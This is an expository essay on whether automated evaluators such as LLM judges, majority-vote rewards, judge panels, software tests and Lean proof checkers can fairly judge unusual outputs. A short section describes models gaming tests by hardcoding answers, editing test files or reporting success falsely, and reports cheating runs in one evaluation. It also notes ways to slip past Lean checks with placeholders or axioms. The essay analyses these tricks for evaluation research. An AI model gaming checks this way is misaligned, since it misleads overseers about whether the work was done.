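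Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely verdicts follow perplexity in *Fairness or Fluency?*, a study of language bias. They asked judges to choose between a correct answer in one language and an incorrect answer in another. For the judge whose results they plot, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even this may overstate the bias, because a judge that can identify the correct answer will both prefer it and assign it a higher probability.

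The judge still treated English and Chinese answers differently when their perplexity was equal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that perplexity can't fully explain language bias. They are probably right, but models split Chinese and English into tokens differently, so equal perplexity per token doesn't mean two answers are equally familiar.

Together, these studies make it likely that judges favour probable text, though the effect is moderate and not uniform. They don't support the claim that self-preference is only a preference for low perplexity. The distinction matters little when a generator judges its own outputs, because likelihood, self-recognition and having the same knowledge gaps in both roles all bias it towards its usual answers.

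### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some training methods use the model's own majority answer instead of a judge. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), does not require known correct answers. The model answers a question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 17 and the model gives the following five answers:

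| Answer | Times given | Reward for matching the majority | Reward for being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training algorithms of this kind usually subtract the group's average reward from each reward. The majority rewards average 0.6, so 17 gets −0.6 and each 12 gets +0.4. Training therefore makes the model give the correct answer, 17, less often and 12 more often, so 17 is even less likely to win the next vote. If the rewards were for correctness, the average would be 0.2 and 17 would get +0.8. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because if 60% of the model's answers are 12 and 20% are 17, about 300 of 500 samples will be 12, and 12 will still win the vote.

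The vote counts only final answers, so it can still reward an unusual line of reasoning that leads to a popular result. Rewards for confidence lack this exception. The simplest one is the log-likelihood of the output itself, so the verdict depends only on likelihood and conditional independence fails completely. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses a closely related reward, which is higher when the model concentrates its next-token probabilities on a few options instead of spreading them evenly.

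Such rewards still help in many cases. Zuo and colleagues used them to more than double the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. Zhao and colleagues reported mathematics gains similar to those from training with correct answers.

A majority is often more reliable than a single answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority of five answers is right about 68% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and rewarding the majority answer does more harm than good. In practice, wrong answers often differ from one another, so the correct answer can win with far fewer than half the votes.

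Scattered mistakes also limit the damage when the majority is wrong. Say the five answers are 12, 12, 7, 30 and 45, and the correct answer is 41. The two 12s get an undeserved reward, but the other three wrong answers correctly get nothing. Zuo and colleagues partly attribute their results to this effect.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model from the same Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for rewards based on correct answers. Part of the improvement in such models may therefore come from training itself, whatever the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that majority rewards worked at first, but performance collapsed in long training runs, when the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

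Self-agreement can thus make a model more reliable on tasks it already gets right fairly often, but it can't pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

### Do more judges restore independence?

If one judge is biased or noisy, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose that n judges are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors, the division is only by

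$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which is the effective number of judges. Nine judges with ρ at 0.5 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth no more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine judges' errors on 1,000 items with known labels. It ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 between pairs of judges and averaged 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on those items came from overuse of a single label, "contradiction", which was correct for 16.5% of items overall. An average over ordinary items is weak evidence about novel outputs, on which the correlation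 could be higher or lower.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defense problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed.

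Although the programmers hadn't copied one another, different people made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Similarly, using language models from different companies as judges removes one source of shared error, common weights, but the judges still face the same hard questions and share much of their training text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that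 judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. Both papers mostly study models answering questions, so Kohli's measurement on judges is now the more direct evidence about panels.

Ensembles of reward models have had similar results. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) trained several reward models on the same preferences and combined their scores. The ensemble was harder for a generator to exploit than a single reward model, especially when its members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning. But it didn't eliminate exploitation, because all members sometimes rewarded the same flaw. For example, every member learns from data that contains a preference for length or lists.

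Panels of judges can reduce self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, a committee of five judges from different families wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as often as those of unrelated models. When GPT-5 judged alone, the ratio was 20.15. On the instruction-following benchmark, the committee made no statistically significant difference to any member's ratio. The judges also shared errors. When every generator had failed a requirement, the correct verdict was always "no", but the judges wrongly answered "yes" together more often than expected by chance.

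Pombal and his co-authors attribute the improvement to the inclusion of high-quality judges, but their analysis doesn't support this. It predicts the average self-preference of a committee's members, not the self-preference of their joint verdict, and this average was higher in committees with more accurate members.

The choice of judges can change a panel's results. In *Who Judges Matters*, panels with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

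Panels are limited by shared bias as well as by correlation. Voting averages out random errors, but it makes a shared bias worse. Evaluator B in the earlier example accepts 30% of good improbable outputs. If nine judges had that acceptance rate and their errors were independent, a majority would accept a good improbable output only about 10% of the time. The panel would find about 2 of the 20, compared with 6 for a single judge.

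Under a different voting rule, where one acceptance out of nine is enough, the independent panel finds about 19 of the 20 good outputs. It also accepts about 85 of the 980 bad improbable outputs, since each judge wrongly accepts 1% of them. If the nine judges are worth only about two independent ones, the same rule finds roughly 10 good outputs and accepts about 20 bad ones. Anyone looking for novel outputs should therefore examine those that split the panel as well as those that win the vote.

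Adding another language model of the same kind does little. With Kohli's average correlation, a tenth judge raises the effective number from 2.18 to 2.21. An equally accurate evaluator with unrelated errors would raise it to about 3.2 if the verdicts were weighted optimally, or to about 2.6 if all ten were weighted equally. Such an evaluator would probably have to do something other than read the output.

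## Executable tests

Running a program gives an evaluator evidence that reading it doesn't. Let a test suite's inputs be x₁ to xₙ, and let each check c return 1 if it accepts the program's output and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict on a program p is

$$V(p) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} c_k\big(x_k,\, p(x_k)\big)$$

which is 1 only if every check succeeds. If another program returns the same outputs on these inputs, it gets the same verdict, however odd its code looks. This is behavioral invariance. The likelihood of the code doesn't appear in the formula.

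### Two sorting programs

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list from smallest to largest, and a model writes these two:

```python
def ordinary(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(a)):
            if a[i] > a[j]:
                a[i], a[j] = a[j], a[i]
    return a

def unusual(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(len(a)):
            if a[i] < a[j]:
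                a[i], a[j] = a[j], a[i]
    return a
```

The first program compares each number with the ones after it and swaps any pair in the wrong order. The second looks like a faulty copy of the first. Its comparison appears reversed, and its inner loop returns to the start of the list each time, which should undo earlier work. Many reviewers would reject it. A reviewer who changed only the comparison to match the first program would get a program that sorts from largest to smallest.

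The second program sorts every list correctly. The computer scientist Stanley Fung published it in 2021 as a curiosity. The first pass moves the largest number to the front, and each later pass inserts the next number into its place among those before it. The list [3, 1, 2] stays the same on the first pass, becomes [1, 3, 2] on the second and [1, 2, 3] on the third. Both programs pass a test suite with the inputs [3, 1, 2], [5, 5, 1], [−2, 10, 0] and the empty list.

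The reviewer would be right that the unusual program makes more comparisons: a million for 1,000 numbers, against 499,500 for the ordinary one. If speed matters, the suite needs a test for it, which the unusual program may deserve to fail.

Behavioral invariance protects an unusual program only if it behaves like a program that the suite accepts. Suppose a task asks for a shortest route between two towns, and two routes tie. A test that compares the answer with one stored route will reject a program that returns the other. If familiar programs usually return the stored route and unusual programs usually return the other, the verdicts depend on likelihood even among equally good programs, although the test doesn't inspect the code. A suite is guaranteed to satisfy conditional independence only if it accepts exactly the programs that do the task.

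### Searching with a scorer

Scorers can judge thousands of programs unattended, so researchers have built search systems around them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines, drew millions of samples from the model, and found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

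Its successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented, can evolve whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples. The loop works as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function.
2. The system draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
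3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the scoring function on the result. It can start with easy cases, so that hopeless programs cost little.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps a varied population of programs instead of only the top scorers, because a mediocre program can contain an idea that is useful in a later one.

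The most publicized result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of splitting a specific three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, one for each multiplication. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for such splittings. The scorer ran each program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest pieces it reached and how often it reached that number. The scorer also rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that a method that was only approximately right couldn't pass.

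The search began with a standard optimization program and took 15 edits. One addition randomly replaces some of the values being optimized with noise, to encourage exploration. A careful reviewer could easily have mistaken it for a bug and removed it. Novikov and his co-authors don't report how likely the model was to write the final program, but a single request would presumably almost never have produced it.

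Later systems suggest that the method doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat the published AlphaEvolve results on five of nine benchmarks.

### What the scorer left out

AlphaEvolve's scorer established that the matrix method was exact and counted its multiplications. It didn't count additions, measure running time or assess whether anyone needed the method. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, noted that one multiplication of complex numbers takes three multiplications of real ones. For matrices of real numbers, the new method would therefore need between 50 and 144 multiplications, more than Strassen's 49. The scorer's count couldn't have revealed this problem because it treated real and complex multiplications alike. Later the same month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic resolved the objection by publishing an equivalent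 method with 48 multiplications that needs only rational coefficients.

Davis also doubts that some of the results are interesting. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it, beating the record of 592. A scorer can check such an arrangement completely. Davis, who stresses that he isn't a mathematician, suspects that the work behind the earlier record was more fruitful because it came from a study of symmetries and from better optimization methods. But mathematicians have found some of the system's output useful. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and two of the constructions led co-author Terence Tao to write further papers. In most cases the system only rediscovered the best known solution. Georgiev and colleagues judge it good at finding combinations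 of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Scorers can also be wrong about what they do check. For example, some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can test it at only a limited number of points. A function that dips below zero between two test points gets a good score even though it is invalid. Georgiev and colleagues found that the search exploited gaps of this kind instead of solving the problem. The search keeps such functions because they score well, not out of any intent to deceive.

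AlphaEvolve lets users have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as a program's simplicity, and discard programs that fail this grading. This may be sensible, but a model that favors probable text can reject a working program because it looks strange, which the test run was supposed to prevent.

The scorer also depends on who writes it. One geometry problem asks how many cylinders can all touch one another, and the obvious score is the number that touch. Georgiev and colleagues did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, because it gives credit for near misses. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they worked over many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead to valid solutions. The problems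 may explain the difference, since a mathematical problem often states precisely what counts as a solution.

### Tests that expect one solution

Most software tests weren't written to judge unfamiliar programs. A developer who fixes a bug writes tests for that fix, and those tests may depend on details that another correct fix wouldn't share.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, uses tests like these for 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and its solution has to pass hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious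 flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the task hadn't specified. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a solution that does the same work in a function with another name fails before any test of its behavior can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't described. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three even though the task described only one.

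OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, 82 of the 500 would be flawed, or about 16%.

A test that requires the name `get_annotation` can reject a correct solution because it differs from the original. It accepts solutions that resemble the original, including remembered ones, and a model that saw the original during training is probably more likely to produce those. OpenAI found evidence of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI probed three models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce details of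 some tasks or their fixes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 of these, and engineers reviewing them separately confirmed 249. Both reviews covered only the 286, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With so many broken tasks, some of those passes probably reflect weak tests or lucky guesses about unstated requirements.

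### Too few tests

Narrow tests reject good programs, but a suite can also accept bad programs if it has too few tests. For example, a third sorting program, `sorted(set(a))`, removes repeated numbers before it sorts. It passes three of the four tests above and fails only [5, 5, 1], so the suite would accept it without that test.

If a fault affects a fraction f of possible inputs, n random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Ten tests miss a fault that affects 1% of inputs about 90% of the time, and 300 tests miss it about 5% of the time. HumanEval, an early set of 164 Python problems, had only a handful of tests per problem. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded the tests about 80-fold, and many programs that had passed the original tests turned out to be wrong.

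Larger suites haven't removed the problem. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro named insufficient tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of its tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agents had found. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) had models rewrite 212 changes to open-source projects, ran the projects' own test suites and then inspected the changes by hand. Passing the suite did not guarantee that a change was correct. In some cases the model had changed nothing, which can still pass if the suite has no test for the new behavior.

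Because some tests are missing, an unusual program that passes its tests is probably somewhat less certain to be correct than an ordinary program that passes, though none of these studies measured the difference. People choose test inputs where ordinary solutions tend to go wrong, such as empty lists or repeated numbers. The unusual sorting program could have had a fault that no ordinary one has, for example on lists whose largest number comes last, and nobody would have thought to test for it.

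### Tests written by a model

Good tests take a long time to write, so developers increasingly generate them with a model, often the one that wrote the program. The tests can then contain the same mistake as the program about what the task requires.

Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list. For [5, 5, 3] the answer is 3. If a model tends to overlook the word "distinct", most of its programs return 5, and a test that it writes will probably expect 5 too. Running the programs against such a test doesn't catch the error, because the expected answer came from the same model. The wrong programs pass and the rare program that returns 3 fails, much as the rare correct answer lost the majority vote in the previous section.

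Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured part of this effect with five models. They had each model write ten programs per task, kept faulty ones whose faults were hard to expose, and asked the same model for tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty program, and 25% when it saw only the task description.

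Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap. The number of tests doesn't explain the gap, because some of the less successful methods produced more tests. The tests based on the description often triggered faults at a lower rate than the others, but still detected more of them. This suggests that many of the other tests used an input that triggered the fault but expected the wrong result. However, Konstantinou and his co-authors didn't examine the expected results directly.

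Even at the better rate, three quarters of the faults went undetected. This is partly because the faults were selected to be hard. It may also be partly because a model can misread the description the same way when it starts afresh. Giving the description to a different model would help to separate these two causes, but the experiment didn't include this.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 233 real bugs from Java projects and the developers' fixes. They gave 11 models either the faulty or the fixed version of a method and asked for tests. One method compares two pieces of text and should treat them as equal if their contents match, even when the program stores them differently. The faulty version returns "not equal" in that case, and a model given this version wrote a test that required that result.

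| What the model saw | Tests that require the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Description derived from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| That description and the faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The percentages are small because most tests concern behavior that both versions share. On average, the models that saw faulty code wrote at least one test requiring the bug for 62 of 318 methods, and at least one test catching it for 45. When they worked from the derived description alone, they wrote tests requiring the bug for 48 methods and tests catching it for 73. The description helped only when the code was removed from the prompt.

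Zhao and colleagues also measured the tests' average log-probability per token. With the faulty code in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 rated tests that required the bug as more probable (−1.21) than tests that caught it (−1.30). With the corrected code, the order reversed, to −1.31 and −1.23. Two other models shifted in the same direction. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from corrected code also wrote the most bug-requiring tests from faulty code, presumably because they followed the code more closely in both cases. Using a more capable model may therefore not prevent bug-requiring tests.

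Model-written tests can also reject a correct program. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran tests written by three systems against the correct HumanEval solutions and found that many checked for the wrong behavior.

Measures of test quality can miss all this. Coverage, the most common measure, is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, but a test can execute every line and still check for the wrong answer. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, coverage was above 90% in almost every condition and had no consistent relationship with the number of faults detected. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was a moderate and sometimes strong guide to bug detection when the model had worked from correct code. Its results differed when the model had worked from faulty code,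 which is when people need the tests.

### Passing without doing the task

A program can also pass by exploiting the tests without doing the task. A sorting function could check for the four inputs in the suite and return a stored answer for each. A model with access to the test files could edit them, look up the expected results or make the program report success before any test runs. Training reinforces this behavior if such programs earn the same reward as programs that do the task.

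Evaluators have to decide how to count runs in which a model cheats. When METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks models can complete, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's score depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops those runs.

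Hidden tests and locked files prevent the simplest tricks. Catching the rest usually requires someone to read the code or the model's record of its work, so the judgment again depends on the reader's sense of what a normal program looks like. A reviewer looking for tricks might well flag the unusual sorting program. It's safer to run a suspicious program on fresh inputs, because a program that relies on stored answers will fail while the unusual sorting program will still work.

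### Specifying the result

Many of these failures occur because a test contains one particular answer or one particular way of reaching it. Property-based testing avoids this by stating what must be true of any correct output. For a sorting program that turns the list x into the list y, two properties are enough:

$$y_i \le y_{i+1} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \operatorname{count}(v, y) = \operatorname{count}(v, x) \ \text{ for every value } v$$

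A program can test a sorting function by generating random lists and checking that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first property but fails the second, as does `sorted(set(a))` on any list with a repeated number. AlphaEvolve's scorer for the sphere problem also checks properties, and accepts any arrangement in which the spheres touch the central one without overlapping.

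The choice of random inputs still matters. A list of ten numbers drawn from 1 to 20 contains a repeat about 93% of the time. If the numbers are drawn from 1 to 1 billion, a repeat almost never occurs, and the program that deletes repeats will pass.

For some tasks, it's hard to write down properties that are both simple and complete. Checking that a route connects two towns is easy, but checking that no shorter route exists means solving the problem again. Differential testing solves it again with a second program and compares the results. The second program can be very slow, for instance one that tries every possible route on a small map, as long as it's correct. The test should compare the lengths of the two routes rather than the routes themselves, so that a program still passes if it returns a different route of the same length.

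When programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but a vote among programs from the same generator won't reliably settle which. Programs that agree can also all be wrong, because separately written programs can share faults, as Knight and Leveson found. A slow program that uses a different method is a better reference than another attempt at the fast one, though a person still has to check that it solves the right problem. Unless there are very few possible inputs, random testing leaves some untried, and covering those requires a proof.

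## Proof checkers and game results

A person reading a proof may be misled by how familiar a step looks, and so accept a wrong step or give up on a correct one. A proof checker can check the steps instead, if the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language. Lean, which was used in the recent cases below, is both a formal language and a checker for it.

### How Lean checks a proof

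In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. One rule of inference therefore looks like this:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash f : P \to Q \qquad \Gamma \vdash a : P}{\Gamma \vdash f\,a : Q}$$

Given a list of assumptions Γ, if f proves "P implies Q" and a proves P, then f applied to a proves Q. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether a proof is valid, contains this rule and a fairly short list of others. It examines the proof object piece by piece and rejects the whole proof if any piece breaks a rule.

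People and models rarely write out a full proof object themselves. They write commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify both sides of an equation, and Lean expands these into the proof object. Tactics can be large programs with bugs, but a faulty tactic isn't enough to prove a false theorem, because Lean's kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

This procedure does not use the likelihood of a proof. A valid proof with strange, unnecessary steps is accepted just as the textbook version is. Apart from bugs in the kernel and limits on time and memory, the kernel accepts all valid formal proofs and rejects all invalid ones. Its verdict therefore depends only on whether the proof is valid, which satisfies conditional independence.

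A generator can still try to get around the kernel by leaving a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, declaring the conclusion as an axiom, or redefining a word in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial. To defend against all three, the benchmark described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator holds a trusted copy of the statement and requires the submission to prove exactly that statement, using only Lean's three standard axioms. It then rechecks the entire proof in the kernel from scratch. The result still depends on the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox working correctly. Epoch AI concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

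### Does the statement say what it should?

Comparator can't tell whether the trusted statement deserves trust. A single wrong symbol can ruin it. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here are two attempts to formalize it, where N and p are whole numbers from 0 upwards:

$$\forall N\ \exists p:\ \ p > N \ \wedge\ p \text{ is prime} \ \wedge\ p+2 \text{ is prime}$$

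$$\forall N\ \exists p:\ \ p > N \ \rightarrow\ (p \text{ is prime} \ \wedge\ p+2 \text{ is prime})$$

The first statement is the twin prime conjecture, which is famously hard to prove. The second has an "if" where the first has an "and", and a beginner can prove it by choosing p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than N, the condition is never met and the statement is true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, although it proves nothing about twin primes.

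Sometimes the original wording doesn't determine which formal statement is right. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an AI agent that worked on a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several standard definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another. The problem is still open under a third.

Formal proofs are worth having even though a person must check the statement, because reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. Of the 68 statements in Epoch AI's benchmark, 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. A model wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, it said that its staff weren't Lean experts and that it was looking for more reviewers.

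Translation into Lean can also act as a filter, like the sampling filters that discard improbable text before any evaluator sees it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. Even a good proof may therefore never be checked by Lean's kernel if it draws on mathematics nobody has formalized. It is unclear whether this affects improbable proofs more than ordinary ones, since an improbable proof can also be short and elementary.

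### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It published the proof as a paper and in a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found they don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order using four more derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and it relies on a somewhat different argument.

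Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof is no evidence for the reasoning in the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

A much smaller example shows how such a mismatch can arise. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and his co-authors gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean. Because the theorem is true, the chatbot could return a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted it. Anyone who took its acceptance as a check on the original argument would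 have been misled.

In another test, the chatbot replaced a correct proof about matrices with a different correct proof. The replacement still proved the theorem, but the idea in a novel proof may matter more than the theorem. A translator that falls back on arguments to which it assigns high probability could remove that idea and still return code that Lean accepts. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

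Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result, and most mathematical papers are probably far from the worst case, so the mismatches found in a real paper are more worrying.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

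OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. Lean's kernel catches this kind of sign error because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before.

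Three withdrawals are weak evidence of the error rate, since hardly anyone can have read the rest in a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also some errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

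It is unclear whether the Lean proofs solve the original problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched those problems.

Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

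Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge one of the headline results. It called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. The model may have been right, but a judge that relied only on how rarely such claims hold up would have given a correct proof the same verdict.

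An unsolicited proof is much more likely to be correct if Lean accepts it, however badly the paper reads. Without that check, deleting the proof unread can be reasonable. Suppose one claimed proof in 50 is good, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. Acceptance then raises the odds that a proof is good from 1:49 to about 20,000:1. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statement matches the claimed theorem.

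Even a correct proof of the intended statement may not interest anyone. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself.

### Erdős problems, solved and already solved

Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Bloom collects them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. According to the online briefing *AI and Math State of the Art*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found ten existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom's site had listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

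GPT-5 had done something useful by finding these papers, since even the person who maintains the list had missed them. But a proof checker wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because it would have accepted any correct solution, old or new.

Epoch AI's benchmark makes such a mix-up less likely. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 despite considerable effort to resolve them. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of the first five models, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the others none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

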